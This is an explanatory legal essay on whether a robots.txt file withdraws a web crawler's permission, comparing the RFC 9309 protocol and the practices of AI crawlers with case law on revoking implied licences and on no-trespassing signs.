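# Does robots.txt withdraw permission to crawl? The land-law rule on revoked licences applied to web crawlers

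## What robots.txt says and what permission means in trespass law

A robots.txt file is a public text file at the root of a website in which the site's operator asks automated programs, mainly crawlers, not to fetch certain paths. Crawlers fetch web pages, usually by following links from one page to the next. Search engines use them to build their indexes, and AI companies use them to collect text for training models. A crawler that ignores the file can still fetch the page unless the operator has also put up a technical barrier.

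Under trespass law, someone who walks up a garden path to knock at the door is normally not a trespasser, because custom gives visitors permission to do that. They become one if the owner tells them to go and they stay. In lawsuits since 2000, website owners have similarly argued that an open website gives crawlers permission to visit, and that the owner can withdraw it. Whether a line in robots.txt is enough to withdraw it is still unsettled. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (Chang and He, 2025) describes the legal consequences of ignoring the file as ambiguous, three decades after it came into use.

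### From a mailing list to an internet standard

Martijn Koster, a webmaster, created the first version of the standard in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Most robot authors on a mailing list had agreed on a text by 30 June of that year. That text, the Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), mentions robots that swamped servers with rapid-fire requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, or accessed scripts with side effects, such as voting. In his announcement of 3 July, also titled *A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, Koster (1994) called the file a method of "guiding robots away from certain areas" of a server and said it would also suit people who "simply don't want to serve robots".

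The 1994 text describes crawling in the language of visits and hospitality. Robots had gone where they "weren't welcome", and if the file is empty, all robots will "consider themselves welcome". One sample file, which shuts every robot out of the whole site, carries the comment "go away". This language suits a comparison with permission to enter land, but the text treats compliance as a courtesy. It describes the standard as "not enforced by anybody" and as a common facility that robot authors offered to site owners. A stricter draft two years later, *A Method for Web Robots Control* (Koster, 1996), still left it "solely up to the visiting robot" to consult the file and act on it.

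*Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (Koster, 1996) reported that most robot authors had "rapidly embraced" the robots.txt proposal. It remained an informal convention for more than two decades, and developers interpreted it somewhat differently. Koster and three Google employees then took a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309. The standard is not a law; Chang and He point out that the IETF is not a governmental body and that no company has a legal obligation to adopt its standards.

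### How a crawler applies the file

Each participating crawler has a name, called its product token. For example, OpenAI uses a crawler named GPTBot to collect material for training. A robots.txt file consists of groups, each of which starts with one or more "User-agent" lines containing product tokens. These are followed by directives, which are "Allow" or "Disallow" lines that each give a path.

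*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), published as RFC 9309, sets out how a crawler determines which rules apply to it. The crawler fetches the robots.txt file and looks for a group of rules with its own token, ignoring differences in capitalization. If it finds several such groups, it merges them. If it finds none, it uses the group marked "*". If there is no "*" group either, no rules apply.

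The "*" group applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own. If a site owner closes /archive/ to everyone under "*" and then adds a separate group for one crawler, with a single line about /drafts/, the owner has opened /archive/ to that crawler, perhaps unintentionally. A sample file in the 1994 text relies on this rule to keep all robots out of a directory of maps except one called "cybermapper", which has its own group with nothing disallowed.

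The crawler compares the path of the page it is about to fetch with each directive in the group that applies to it, and follows the directive with the longest match. If a group allows /example/page/ and disallows /example/page/disallowed.gif, the crawler may fetch everything in that directory except that image. If an Allow and a Disallow are equivalent, the crawler should follow the Allow. If no directive matches, it may fetch the page.

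Under the protocol, then, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule in robots.txt covers, and it may fetch anything on the site if the file is missing. RFC 9309 treats the file as missing when the server answers the request for it with an error code from 400 to 499. That range includes 404 ("not found") but also, oddly, 403 ("forbidden"), so denying a crawler access to robots.txt does not close the rest of the site to it. Koster's 1996 draft recommended the opposite, that a robot meeting a 401 or 403 should regard the whole site as closed. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns site owners that blocking its crawlers' IP addresses may not secure a lasting opt-out, because the block impedes its ability to read the file.

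If the server instead returns an error code from 500 to 599, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. After a reasonably long time (30 days is the standard's example), the crawler may either treat the robots.txt file as missing, which opens the whole site again, or keep using an old copy of the file.

Crawlers may also keep a copy of the file instead of fetching it before every page, but they should not use the copy for more than 24 hours unless the file is unreachable. Koster's 1996 draft had a default of seven days. If an owner tries to withdraw permission by adding a Disallow line at noon on Monday, a crawler using an older copy may still fetch the forbidden pages on Tuesday morning without violating the standard.

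### "Requested to honor"

Two passages in the introduction to RFC 9309 bear on whether the file can withdraw permission. The first concerns how strongly the rules bind crawlers, and its wording became weaker between the first draft and the published standard. In the first IETF draft of the *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2019) wrote of rules that crawlers "MUST obey". By the November 2021 draft, Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2021) had softened this to "expected to obey". Roman Danyliw, a member of the IETF's steering group, thought even that was too strong because there was no enforcement mechanism, nor even a requirement that a crawler check for the file. In his comment of 14 June 2022, on the ballot page for the IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), he suggested "requested to honor", and the published standard uses his phrase.

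This wording makes it harder to treat a Disallow line as the equivalent of "get off my land", because a request leaves the choice with the person who receives it. But "please don't come in" is also a request in form, and most people would take it as a refusal. Under the standard, a crawler that has successfully downloaded the file also "MUST follow the parseable rules". In IETF documents, a capitalised MUST describes what a program has to do to conform to the standard, so it creates no duty towards the site's owner. It still weakens the argument that a Disallow line is only a suggestion to a crawler whose operator claims to follow the standard.

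The second passage is a single sentence: "These rules are not a form of access authorization." It was in the 2019 draft and stayed in each time the sentence before it was softened. On a broad reading, it means that the file has no role in deciding who may enter. Engineers would probably read it more narrowly, as a warning that the file does not check anyone's identity or lock anything. The narrower reading fits the rest of the document better, because the security section refers owners who want to control access to HTTP authentication, which lets a server demand credentials such as a password. If that is all the sentence means, it does not settle whether robots.txt can withdraw permission, since a householder can withdraw a guest's permission by asking them to leave, without locking a door.

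A more recent IETF draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), uses different wording again. The draft, which would update RFC 9309, describes the file's core function as stating "the expectations of the server operator" about which paths crawlers can visit. It would let the operator add a separate line about use, saying, for example, that crawlers may fetch a page but nobody should train AI on it. At present, operators often have to rely on a single Disallow line to cover both fetching and use. OpenAI treats a disallowed GPTBot as a sign that the site's content should not go into training its models, and Anthropic treats a restriction on its training crawler, ClaudeBot, as covering the site's future material. Trespass law concerns the fetching, while what a company may do with text it already holds is mostly a matter for copyright.

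### One file and three programs

Here is a short robots.txt file of a kind that a news site might publish:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
```

The group for GPTBot contains one directive, which covers the whole site because every path begins with a slash. GPTBot may fetch only robots.txt itself. The line about /archive/ does not affect GPTBot.

If a start-up launches a crawler called NewBot the week after the site's owner wrote the file, no group will name it. NewBot therefore falls back to the "*" group, which keeps it out of /archive/ and lets it fetch the rest. The owner may have wanted no AI company to take anything, and named GPTBot because it was the only such crawler the owner had heard of. That wish does not appear in the file, so NewBot can copy every article outside the archive for the purpose the owner dislikes and still comply with RFC 9309.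 The problem hardly arose in the early years, when site owners made little use of rules for individual robots, as Koster noted in his 1996 evaluation, but it affects owners who have to name each AI crawler separately. One way around it is a general signal against AI training, which Anthropic began to recognise on 30 October 2026 for sites whose files do not mention ClaudeBot. Where a file does name ClaudeBot, that rule takes priority.

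The last program fetches single pages for a user. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, OpenAI may open a web page with an agent called ChatGPT-User. Its token is different from GPTBot, so the ban on GPTBot does not cover it. Under the file's syntax, the "*" rules apply instead, which bar it from /archive/ and leave the rest open. But OpenAI states that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person initiated the visit. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Anthropic says that its comparable agent, Claude-User, follows the file. The same two lines about /archive/ can therefore stop Claude-User but not ChatGPT-User.

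A program like this would not be a crawler under Koster's 1996 definition, which covered programs that retrieve a document and then, recursively, all the documents it refers to. RFC 9309 defines crawlers more loosely as "automated clients", with search engines as the example, and that could include an assistant opening one page. Site owners do try to keep such programs out. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that, according to TollBit, a company that tracks AI bots, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages in the first half of 2026 on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it. TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's stated policy, so the figure includes cases where the operator had never agreed to follow the rule.

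### Licence and trespass

The legal position of GPTBot, NewBot and ChatGPT-User depends on a few terms that are much older than the web. In trespass law, a licence is permission to enter or use property in a way that would otherwise be a trespass. It doesn't require a document or payment. A dinner guest has a licence to be in the house, and a shopper has one to be on the shop floor but not in the stockroom. A licence can be limited by place, time and purpose, and someone who goes beyond those limits is there without a licence.

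An implied licence is permission that the law infers from custom or conduct. A stranger who walks up to a front door and knocks has one. Crawlers arguably have one too, because site owners put pages on a public server, ask for no password and generally hope that search engines will find them. The protocol's default supports this argument, since it allows a crawler to fetch whatever no rule forbids. But the default is not conclusive, because engineers wrote it and most site owners have probably never read it.

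Revocation is the withdrawal of a licence by the person entitled to give it. An owner who has merely allowed someone in can usually revoke that permission without giving a reason, though the land cases govern how the owner must do so and how long the visitor then has to leave.

Trespass to land means entering land without permission or staying after permission has ended. The person in possession can sue without proving any damage. Someone who trespasses by crossing a field is liable even if they leave no trace, if only for a token sum.

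A website is not land, however. A crawler touches at most a server, which is a chattel, the legal word for a movable thing. Trespass to chattels is unpermitted interference with movable property, and in most US states the owner has to prove harm, such as the crawler's requests slowing the server down. A single crawler reading pages at a moderate pace may cause no such harm. Chang and He consider the tort too limited for cases where a crawler ignores robots.txt and the harm is intangible, and they turn instead to negligence and to the theory that the crawler's operator accepts a contract by fetching the file and then the pages.

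A court applying the land rule to a crawler must therefore first decide whether the crawler had permission. If it never did, the owner had nothing to withdraw, and the wording of robots.txt matters much less. If it did, the court must decide whether the file withdrew that permission, which depends partly on whether a notice addressed to "*" counts as telling a particular company to stay out. The court must then decide whether crawling after withdrawal is actionable without harm. Trespass to land is actionable without harm, but trespass to a server in most US states is not, so an owner who proves that the crawler continued after permission was withdrawn can still lose the trespass claim.

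## The visitor told to leave: how permission to enter land is withdrawn

Much of the English law on withdrawing permission comes from the trials of people who fought police officers who had entered their homes. Assaulting a constable in the execution of his duty is a separate offence, and an officer who is trespassing is normally acting outside that duty. Defendants therefore argued that they had told the officer to leave before any violence, and courts had to decide when a lawful visitor became a trespasser.

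Later judges usually start from *Robson v Hallett* (1967). According to LawTeacher's *Robson v Hallett* (2018), a police sergeant and two constables went to a house to ask about some offences. One of the defendants, who lived there, let the sergeant in while the constables stayed outside. The defendant's father ordered the sergeant to leave. The sergeant was on his way out when the defendant jumped on his back.

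If the father's order had immediately made the sergeant a trespasser, the defendant would not have assaulted an officer in the execution of his duty. The Divisional Court upheld the conviction in ICLR's *Robson and Another v. Hallett* (1967). Lord Parker, the Chief Justice, said that a visitor whose licence has ended must have a reasonable time to leave, though "no doubt it will be a very short time". Lord Justice Diplock said the sergeant was not a trespasser as long as he went reasonably quickly "out of the front door, down the steps and out of the gate". Diplock added that the lawyers had found no earlier authority on these points because nobody had thought it plausible to question them.

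A visitor's permission to be on land ends when someone entitled to withdraw it does so clearly and the withdrawal reaches the visitor. The visitor then has a reasonable time to leave, and becomes a trespasser by staying longer, even if no harm results. Robson was an easy case on most of these points because the father shouted at the sergeant in his own house, which left little doubt about what he wanted or whether the sergeant had heard.

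### Permission nobody spoke

Householders rarely give express permission to people who walk up their paths, so the law implies it. In *Halliday v Nevill* (1984), police followed a disqualified driver onto the open driveway of someone else's house and arrested him there. Four of the five judges in the High Court of Australia held that the officers had an implied licence to enter. If the path or driveway is unobstructed, the gate is unlocked and no notice forbids entry, members of the public have implied permission to come to the door on lawful business. This permission also covers other harmless errands, such as fetching a stray child.

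An occupier who has done nothing to negate that permission can't defeat it later by saying they never meant to give it. The same judges held that an occupier can prevent the licence from arising or revoke it later. Locking the gate prevents it from arising, but once a visitor is at the door, the occupier has to tell them to leave.

In the High Court of Australia case *Roy v O'Neill* (2020), police had knocked at a flat to check whether a woman was obeying a domestic violence order. Chief Justice Kiefel reasoned that society would be unworkable if every visitor needed express permission, so the common law implies permission to enter for legitimate purposes that neither interfere with the occupier's possession nor injure anyone there. Injury can include an affront to someone's dignity. Police who come only to search the house have no implied licence even to walk up the path, so they need a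 warrant or some other legal power.

Revoking permission makes no difference to someone who has an independent legal right to enter. Justice Brennan made this point in a separate judgment in *Halliday*, writing that an officer who has grounds for an arrest needs more than a licence, because the occupier could otherwise frustrate the arrest by revoking the licence.

### How clear the words must be

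"Please leave now" is clear enough. The hard cases involve people who are angry, drunk or arguing about something else.

Two English cases from 1982 concerned householders who told a police officer to "fuck off". In *Snook v Mannion*, the officer stayed, and the court held that whether the words withdrew his licence was a question of fact that depended on the circumstances. LCCSA's *Snook v Mannion (1982)* (1982) records that the householder lost an appeal against a conviction for driving with excess alcohol. In *Gilham v Breidenbach*, the court likewise held that the phrase's meaning depended on context. That seems right, since people use it to mean "go away", but also "I don't believe you" or "I dislike you".

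More polite words can be just as ambiguous. The motorist in *Lambert v Roberts* (1981) repeatedly told officers on his driveway that they were on private property and that he believed they had no right to breathalyse him there. The magistrates treated this as notice to leave. Lord Justice Donaldson could not say they were wrong, but he thought the man's words could also be understood as disputing the officers' power to test him rather than telling them to leave. An appeal court that treats the issue as one of fact will often let such a finding stand, so similar words may end a licence in one case and not in another.

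In *Fullard v Woking Magistrates' Court* (2005), Mr Justice Crane held that the test for whether a visitor has been asked to leave must be objective, so what the occupier privately meant does not settle it. If speaker and listener misunderstand each other, the court must decide whether the words amounted to a request to leave.

The High Court's *Marsden v Crown Prosecution Service* (2014) shows how that test can work against an occupier. John Marsden's partner had flagged down the police and demanded that they remove him from the couple's home. An officer went in with her consent, found Marsden asleep on the couch and came out. When Marsden woke and swore at him through the window, the officer went back in. Marsden then told him, "fuck off this is nothing to do with you". The officer later accepted in cross-examination that this could be interpreted as a request to leave.

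Marsden still lost his appeal against his conviction for resisting the officer. Mr Justice Stewart held that the words could have been mere abuse, so the magistrates were entitled to find that they had not revoked the licence. He also gave weight to the lack of any finding that the officer had understood the words at the time as an order to leave. It isn't obvious why that should matter much if the test is objective, though the officer's understanding is some evidence of how a reasonable listener would have taken the words.

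The High Court of New Zealand was more generous to the person objecting in *Davey v Police* (2019). A constable had walked up a driveway to ask about a car reported for erratic driving. Paul Davey admitted that he was the driver but kept asking whether the constable had a search warrant. The trial judge considered this a misstatement of the law and not a revocation, because the constable didn't need a warrant to be there. On appeal, Justice Brewer held that the repeated question made it clear enough that the constable must leave if he had no warrant. Davey told him outright to go only later. Both judges were considering much the same words, and the trial judge had expressly applied an objective test.

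*Davey* also dealt with who may withdraw permission. Davey was only a visitor, but he could tell the constable to leave because the tenants were briefly away and would have expected him to keep strangers off the property. His 15-year-old daughter, who lived there, could also tell the constable to leave. Their objection overrode the tacit permission of another resident, who rented the converted garage. In *Marsden*, by contrast, Stewart did not decide whether one partner can revoke permission that the other has given and wants to keep in place.

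### Whether the message arrived

The visitor must actually receive the refusal. This separate requirement is easy to overlook because in most of these cases the occupier is standing in front of the visitor.

New Zealand's Independent Police Conduct Authority (IPCA), which investigates complaints against the police, considered a withdrawal of permission in *Police trespass onto private property in Canterbury* (2023). In August 2020, a man the report calls Mr Z emailed his district's police commander to revoke any permission for officers to enter his property. Four months later, two officers walked in through his open gate to serve family court papers on his partner.

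The Authority considered the email perfectly clear. But nobody seemed to have circulated it to all staff in the district, and the Authority had no reason to think the two officers knew about it, so it could not conclude that the email had ended the licence for them. It still found that they had trespassed, because they had walked past a sign telling people to keep out.

The Authority is not a court, and its reasoning on the email takes up only a few sentences. Its conclusion is a little surprising, because ignorance doesn't usually excuse a trespasser. Someone who walks into a stranger's field believing it is a friend's has still trespassed. The best explanation is probably that an implied licence continues until the visitor learns that it has ended, so the officers still had permission and needed no excuse. Perhaps the licence should also end when the visitor ought to have learned of the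 withdrawal, since an owner who wants to keep all police officers out can hardly be expected to write to each of them. The Authority did not explore that possibility.

An occupier can withdraw permission through someone else. In *Morris v Beardmore*, three officers came to a man's house after a road accident, and his son let them in. The man stayed upstairs and sent word through his son that they were trespassers and he did not want them there. They went up to his bedroom anyway and told him to take a breath test. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in 1980 that they could not lawfully demand one while trespassing.

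### A reasonable time to leave

*Robson* gives a visitor time to leave, but a visitor who uses that time to argue may lose it. The sergeant in *Robson* kept his protection because he was already heading for the gate. In *Davis v Lisle* (1936), two police officers went into a garage to ask about a lorry that had been blocking the road. When they were told to get out, one of them produced his police identification, and a man in the garage struck him. The court quashed the man's convictions for assaulting and obstructing an officer in the execution of his duty. Mr Justice Goddard held that the officers had entered lawfully but became trespassers once they had been told to leave and claimed a right to stay.

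An occupier can also use force too soon after asking a visitor to leave. The occupants in *Fullard* had explicitly asked an officer to leave, but the magistrates found that they attacked him before he had a reasonable opportunity to do so. He was therefore still acting in the execution of his duty, and the occupants' appeals failed.

For someone who lives on the land, a reasonable time is much longer. During the Second World War, the British government housed evacuees from Gibraltar in requisitioned flats. The evacuees had licences, not leases, and the minister responsible gave them a week's written notice to leave. In *Minister of Health v Bellotti* (1944), the Court of Appeal held that a week was too short, because the evacuees needed time to find somewhere else to live.

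The evacuees still lost. Lord Greene, the senior judge, held that the letters had clearly ended the licences, even though the one-week deadline had no effect. The minister would have failed if he had sued the day after the week ran out, but by the time he went to court the evacuees had had a reasonable time to leave. So an owner who gives too little time still revokes the licence, but a reasonable period replaces the one in the notice.

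Lord Justice Munby declined to define a reasonable time to leave in *Gibson v Douglas* (2016), a case about a man whom the police had removed from the house he shared with its owner. His remarks, which Garden Court Chambers' *Common law notice requirements* (2017) reproduces, were not necessary to the decision and so do not bind later courts. His examples ranged from a caller at the front door, who gets a few minutes, to the Earl of Macclesfield, who got two years after living in his ancestral castle as a licensee for about ten. Munby thought that the period for someone in Mr Gibson's position would typically be weeks.

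### No need to prove damage

An occupier has long been able to sue without proving damage. In *Halliday*, Brennan quoted Lord Camden's statement in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) that a man who sets foot on another's ground without permission is "liable to an action, though the damage be nothing".

An occupier can win damages against a visitor who enters after permission is withdrawn, even if the visitor does not damage the land. In the High Court of Australia's *Plenty v Dillon* (1991), police officers went onto a farm to serve a summons after the farmer had revoked their implied licence. The lower courts dismissed the farmer's trespass claim, but the High Court reversed them and ordered judgment for damages to be assessed. Justices Gaudron and McHugh accepted that the officers had not damaged the land, but explained that an action for trespass also vindicates the occupier's right to exclusive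 use of it.

### Visitors who have paid

Everything so far concerns a bare licence, which is permission the visitor has not paid or otherwise bargained for. Visitors who have bought a ticket have a better argument for staying, but courts have disagreed for more than a century about how strong it is.

In *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), a man had paid a guinea to enter the enclosure at a racecourse. Lord Eglintoun, who was in charge, had him ordered out and then removed by force. The trial judge told the jury, in a direction reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Licences General*, that Lord Eglintoun could do this without giving a reason or returning the guinea, as long as the man first had a reasonable time to leave. The appeal judges agreed. They held that a right to remain on someone else's land was an interest in property, which required a formal deed, and the man had only a ticket. He might have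 a claim for breach of contract, but he no longer had permission to be there.

Seventy years later the English Court of Appeal avoided this result in *Hurst v Picture Theatres Ltd* (1915). A cinema manager had a man in the audience thrown out because he thought the man hadn't paid. The jury found that he had. The court held that his ticket gave him a licence together with an interest that equity would protect. (Equity is a body of rules, once applied by separate courts, under which judges often enforce a promise where the common law would only award compensation.) Parliament had by then merged the two systems, so the lack of a deed no longer defeated his claim. The cinema could not make him a trespasser halfway through the film, so removing him by force was an assault.

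In *Cowell v The Rosehill Racecourse Company Limited* (1937), another ejected racegoer sued for assault, and a majority of the High Court of Australia followed *Wood* instead of *Hurst*, with Justice Evatt dissenting. Chief Justice Latham observed that fifty thousand people who pay to watch a football match do not acquire fifty thousand interests in the ground. This is the weak point in *Hurst*, because a seat in front of a screen doesn't look much like property. On the Australian view, an owner who revokes a licence in breach of contract still ends it. The customer can claim damages for the breach but has to leave, and the owner may use reasonable force if they refuse.

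English law has since put less weight on property and more on what the parties agreed. In *Winter Garden Theatre v Millennium Productions* (1947), a company had a paid licence to put on plays at a London theatre, and the contract did not say how the theatre's owner could end it. The House of Lords held that the owner could do so by giving reasonable notice, because nothing suggested that the parties had meant the licence to last for ever. Viscount Simon contrasted this with a ticket for a single event, which implies that the holder may stay until the end if they behave.

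If the contract does say how to end the licence, the owner has to follow it. Advertising Sites Ltd rented a wall in north London for its hoardings under an agreement that, after three years, required at least three months' written notice to end it. The wall's owners sent two letters insisting that the agreement was already over. The trial judge said it was "plain as a pikestaff" that the company knew the owners wanted it to leave. But the Court of Appeal held that neither letter counted as three months' notice, so the licence continued (Estates Gazette, *Wallshire Ltd v Advertising Sites Ltd*). The owners could not rely on *Bellotti*, because the evacuees' licences in that case had no express term about notice. If the company had been a bare licensee, the owners could have ended its permission with either letter.

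### The American rule

American lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law published between 1965 and 1979 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts frequently adopt its rules, although it isn't legislation. The Restatement treats permission to enter land as a form of consent. Under section 158, a person is liable if they intentionally enter or remain on someone else's land without consent or another privilege, even if they cause no harm.

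Under section 892, as in *Halliday*, appearances matter, so words or conduct that another person reasonably understands as consent are as effective as actual consent. Section 892A covers how consent ends and any conditions or limits of time and area attached to it. If a farmer lets a neighbour walk across a field on Saturdays, the neighbour has no consent to drive across on Saturday or walk across on Sunday, even if the farmer has revoked nothing.

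Consent loses its legal effect when it ends, but the *Restatement* makes two exceptions. The first is for consent that has become irrevocable "by contract or otherwise". A ticket doesn't necessarily make consent irrevocable. In *Marrone v. Washington Jockey Club* (1913), the US Supreme Court held that a racegoer whom the track had turned away had at most a claim for breach of contract. The second is for consent whose terms, expressly or by implication, allow the person to continue for a while after it ends. If the farmer changes his mind while the neighbour is in the middle of the field, he can tell the neighbour to leave but has to let him walk to the edge.

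## The sign at the gate: notice to people the owner cannot name

An owner can tell a visitor to leave only once the visitor has arrived. By then the visitor has walked up the path and knocked, which is all the implied licence covers. An owner who wants strangers to stay away entirely has to refuse them in advance, without knowing who they will be, usually with a sign. Courts generally accept that a posted notice can prevent a licence from arising or end an existing one, but they disagree about how clear the notice must be and whether it binds someone who never read it.

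### A licence from custom

American judges trace the licence to approach a front door to social habit. Justice Holmes wrote in 1922 that a licence may be "implied from the habits of the country", and Case Clips (2013), a digest from Indiana's courts, quotes the line. Holmes was writing about large stretches of unfenced land, where people wandered, shot and fished until the owner told them to stop.

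The U.S. Supreme Court applied the idea to a house in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), where police without a warrant had taken a drug-sniffing dog onto the porch. Justice Scalia, writing for five of the nine justices, said that custom allows visitors, including police officers, to come up the front path, knock and wait briefly, but they must then leave unless someone asks them to stay. Custom doesn't allow anyone to search the porch with a trained dog, so the officers had gone beyond the licence. Their visit was therefore an unlawful search under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

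Justice Alito's dissent in *Florida v. Joelis Jardines* (2013) described a somewhat wider licence, which also covers mail carriers and people who deliver flyers without meaning to talk to anyone. Both sides assumed that the licence exists even if the owner has never thought about it. The case did not involve a sign, so the justices did not need to decide how an owner opts out.

The High Court of Australia said in *Halliday v Nevill* that an occupier can prevent the licence from arising with a notice or a locked gate. The refusal can cover "visitors generally or particularly designated visitors", so a notice excluding only hawkers does not affect the postman's permission. An excluded visitor who reads the notice before entering never acquires a licence and, unlike one who is told to leave, needs no time to get out. The four majority judges accepted that a householder could, by "appropriate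 steps", turn a driveway into a haven for minor offenders. They did not say how clear a notice must be, because the driveway in *Halliday* had none.

### Four signs in Tahlequah

Two officers in Tahlequah, Oklahoma, had received tips that Ralph Carloss, a convicted felon, had a gun, possibly a machine gun, and was selling methamphetamine. Judge Ebel's lead opinion for a federal appeals court, *United States of America v. Ralph Gene Carloss* (2016), recounts that they parked in the driveway of the house where he was staying and knocked at the front door for several minutes. Carloss came out of the back door and agreed to let them follow him inside, where they saw drug paraphernalia. They used what they saw to get a search warrant and found several methamphetamine labs. Carloss wanted the court to exclude the evidence because the officers had walked past "No Trespassing" signs to reach the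 door.

Two signs, on a post beside the driveway and on a tree in the side yard, read "Private Property No Trespassing". Two others, on a pole at the house side of the driveway and on the front door, read "Hunting, Fishing, Trapping or Trespassing for Any Purpose Is Strictly Forbidden". There was no evidence of a fence. The officers testified that they did not recall seeing any of the signs. The owner of the house testified that her daughter had put them up seven years earlier, when drunks from a nearby bar kept wandering onto the property, and that they were not meant to keep out police investigating crimes.

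Ebel asked what the signs would have conveyed to an objective officer or member of the public, regardless of the owner's purpose. In his view, a "No Trespassing" sign alone does not make it clear that people can't knock. He discounted the three signs in the yard because Carloss had not argued that the yard was part of the curtilage, the area immediately around a home that the Fourth Amendment protects along with the house. Outside the curtilage, signs do not bar the police from entering, even if entering is a trespass at common law.

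Ebel found the remaining sign, the one on the door, ambiguous. People don't usually hunt, fish or trap on a porch, so a visitor could read it as a rule about recreation on the property in general. It did not clearly bar "the mail carrier, pizza deliverer, or police officer" from approaching the door.

Chief Judge Tymkovich agreed with the result but gave a broader reason. Visitors have a presumed licence by custom, so an owner who wants to opt out has to make that plain. The test is whether a reasonable person would conclude that entry was "categorically barred". Everyone already knows that trespassing is forbidden and that walking up to a door to knock is not normally trespassing, so a "No Trespassing" sign may do no more than restate the general rule. He thought a fence or a closed gate could remove the ambiguity, but more signs would not.

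### Gorsuch's dissent

The third judge, Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, thought the signs were about as clear as signs can be. Anyone walking to the door had to pass three of them and then faced a fourth in the middle of the door.

Most of Gorsuch's dissent deals with the form a refusal has to take. At common law, he argued, an owner could revoke a licence by any words or act that showed an intention to revoke it, and no authority required both a sign and a fence. He also asked how visitors could learn something from a three-foot white picket fence that they could not learn from twenty signs. If the problem was the word "trespassing", owners would only need different words. He drafted a mock sign announcing that the implied licence described in two named Supreme Court cases "IS HEREBY REVOKED".

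Gorsuch found a paradox in the lead opinion. It dismissed three signs because they were not on the curtilage, and the fourth, which was on the curtilage, because of its wording. But he also read the opinion narrowly, so that a plain "No Trespassing" sign on the curtilage, with no extra words about hunting, might still bar the police from approaching the door.

Gorsuch rejected the government's own arguments more firmly. Its lawyers had claimed that no householder can revoke officers' right to knock, or at least that the householder can avoid a conversation only by ignoring the knock or, perhaps, by opening the door and ordering the officers to leave. Gorsuch replied that by then the officers have already done everything the licence allows, so the householder has revoked nothing. No judge on the panel adopted the government's position. By his reasoning, an owner needs posted notice because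 an order at the door always comes too late to prevent the visit.

His historical evidence is a little weaker than he suggests. He cites an English case of 1794, in which a landowner had given everyone general notice not to trespass, and an 1817 treatise on the game laws, according to which notice on a board was sufficient "if it could be proved that the defendant had read it". Both concerned whether a trespass was "wilful", which allowed the owner to recover full legal costs. They show that lawyers accepted boards as a way of warning strangers. They are weaker evidence that a board could end a licence, and Carloss would have struggled to provide the proof of reading that the treatise required.

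The judges' disagreement partly reflects an uncertainty in *Jardines*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, points out that the implied licence could depend on whether this particular householder welcomed visitors, which is a question of fact, or on a general rule about what householders normally allow. Four signs are strong evidence that this householder did not welcome visitors, but under a general rule they have to overcome a custom that most visitors know well, which makes Tymkovich's demand for something unmistakable easier to understand.

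### The same dispute in Tennessee

A year later the Tennessee Supreme Court reached the same result by three votes to one. Two investigators had driven up James Christensen's gravel driveway, which was sixty to seventy yards long and had no gate. They smelled methamphetamine when he opened his front door. He had posted several "No Trespassing" signs near the road, where the grass was chin-high on a man of six foot three. One investigator remembered a sign that read "no spraying" but none about trespassing.

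Chief Justice Bivins (2017), in *State of Tennessee v. James Robert Christensen, Jr*, adopted Tymkovich's test. He added that, because the dictionary defines trespass as wrongful entry, a sign against trespassing does not forbid lawful entries such as walking up to knock. He held that such signs will rarely revoke the licence by themselves, but he declined to make that an absolute rule.

The dictionary argument seems too clever. If the sign forbids only what the law already forbids, it does nothing, and owners presumably buy signs to have some effect. An objective test should depend on how ordinary visitors understand the phrase, and the trial produced some evidence of that. Tammy Atkins, who went from house to house in the area to talk about her faith, had seen Christensen's signs a few weeks before the police came. Justice Lee (2017), dissenting in *State of Tennessee v. James Robert Christensen,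 Jr*, noted that Atkins did not go to houses with such signs. One witness can't establish a social norm, but Atkins was just the sort of casual caller for whom the licence exists.

Lee also objected that the decision favours people with money. An owner who can't rely on signs has to put up a fence and a gate, which many people can't afford and some have no room for. Bivins denied that the ruling drew any such distinction.

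By Bivins's count, most courts agreed with him, but courts in Louisiana, Montana, New York and Oregon have given "No Trespassing" signs much more weight against the police, in several cases under their own state constitutions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Christensen's case on 16 January 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Christensen v. Tennessee*, so the disagreement remains.

*Carloss* and *Christensen* are also imperfect guides to trespass law because both defendants were trying to suppress evidence of serious crimes, not suing anyone for walking up to the house. Ebel held that a breach of state trespass law did not settle the constitutional question. A judge hearing an ordinary trespass claim against a salesman who ignored the same four signs could follow Gorsuch without contradicting the result in either case.

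### Purple paint

Legislatures have tried to avoid some of these arguments by defining what counts as notice. In Texas, a person commits criminal trespass by entering property without effective consent after having notice that entry is forbidden. The definition of notice in Public.Law's *Tex. Penal Code Section 30.05* includes a spoken or written communication from the owner, a fence obviously designed to keep intruders out, and signs "reasonably likely to come to the attention of intruders". Food crops visibly under cultivation can also count, according to House Research Organization's *HB 793*, an analysis of the bill that added paint to the list.

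An owner in Texas can also paint purple marks on trees or posts, which saves replacing signs that fall down or disappear. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* sets out the requirements:

| Feature | Requirement in Texas |
|---|---|
| Shape | Vertical line at least 8 inches long and 1 inch wide |
| Height | Bottom of the line between 3 and 5 feet from the ground |
| Position | Clearly visible to anyone approaching the property |
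| Spacing on forest land | No more than 100 feet apart |
| Spacing on other land | No more than 1,000 feet apart |

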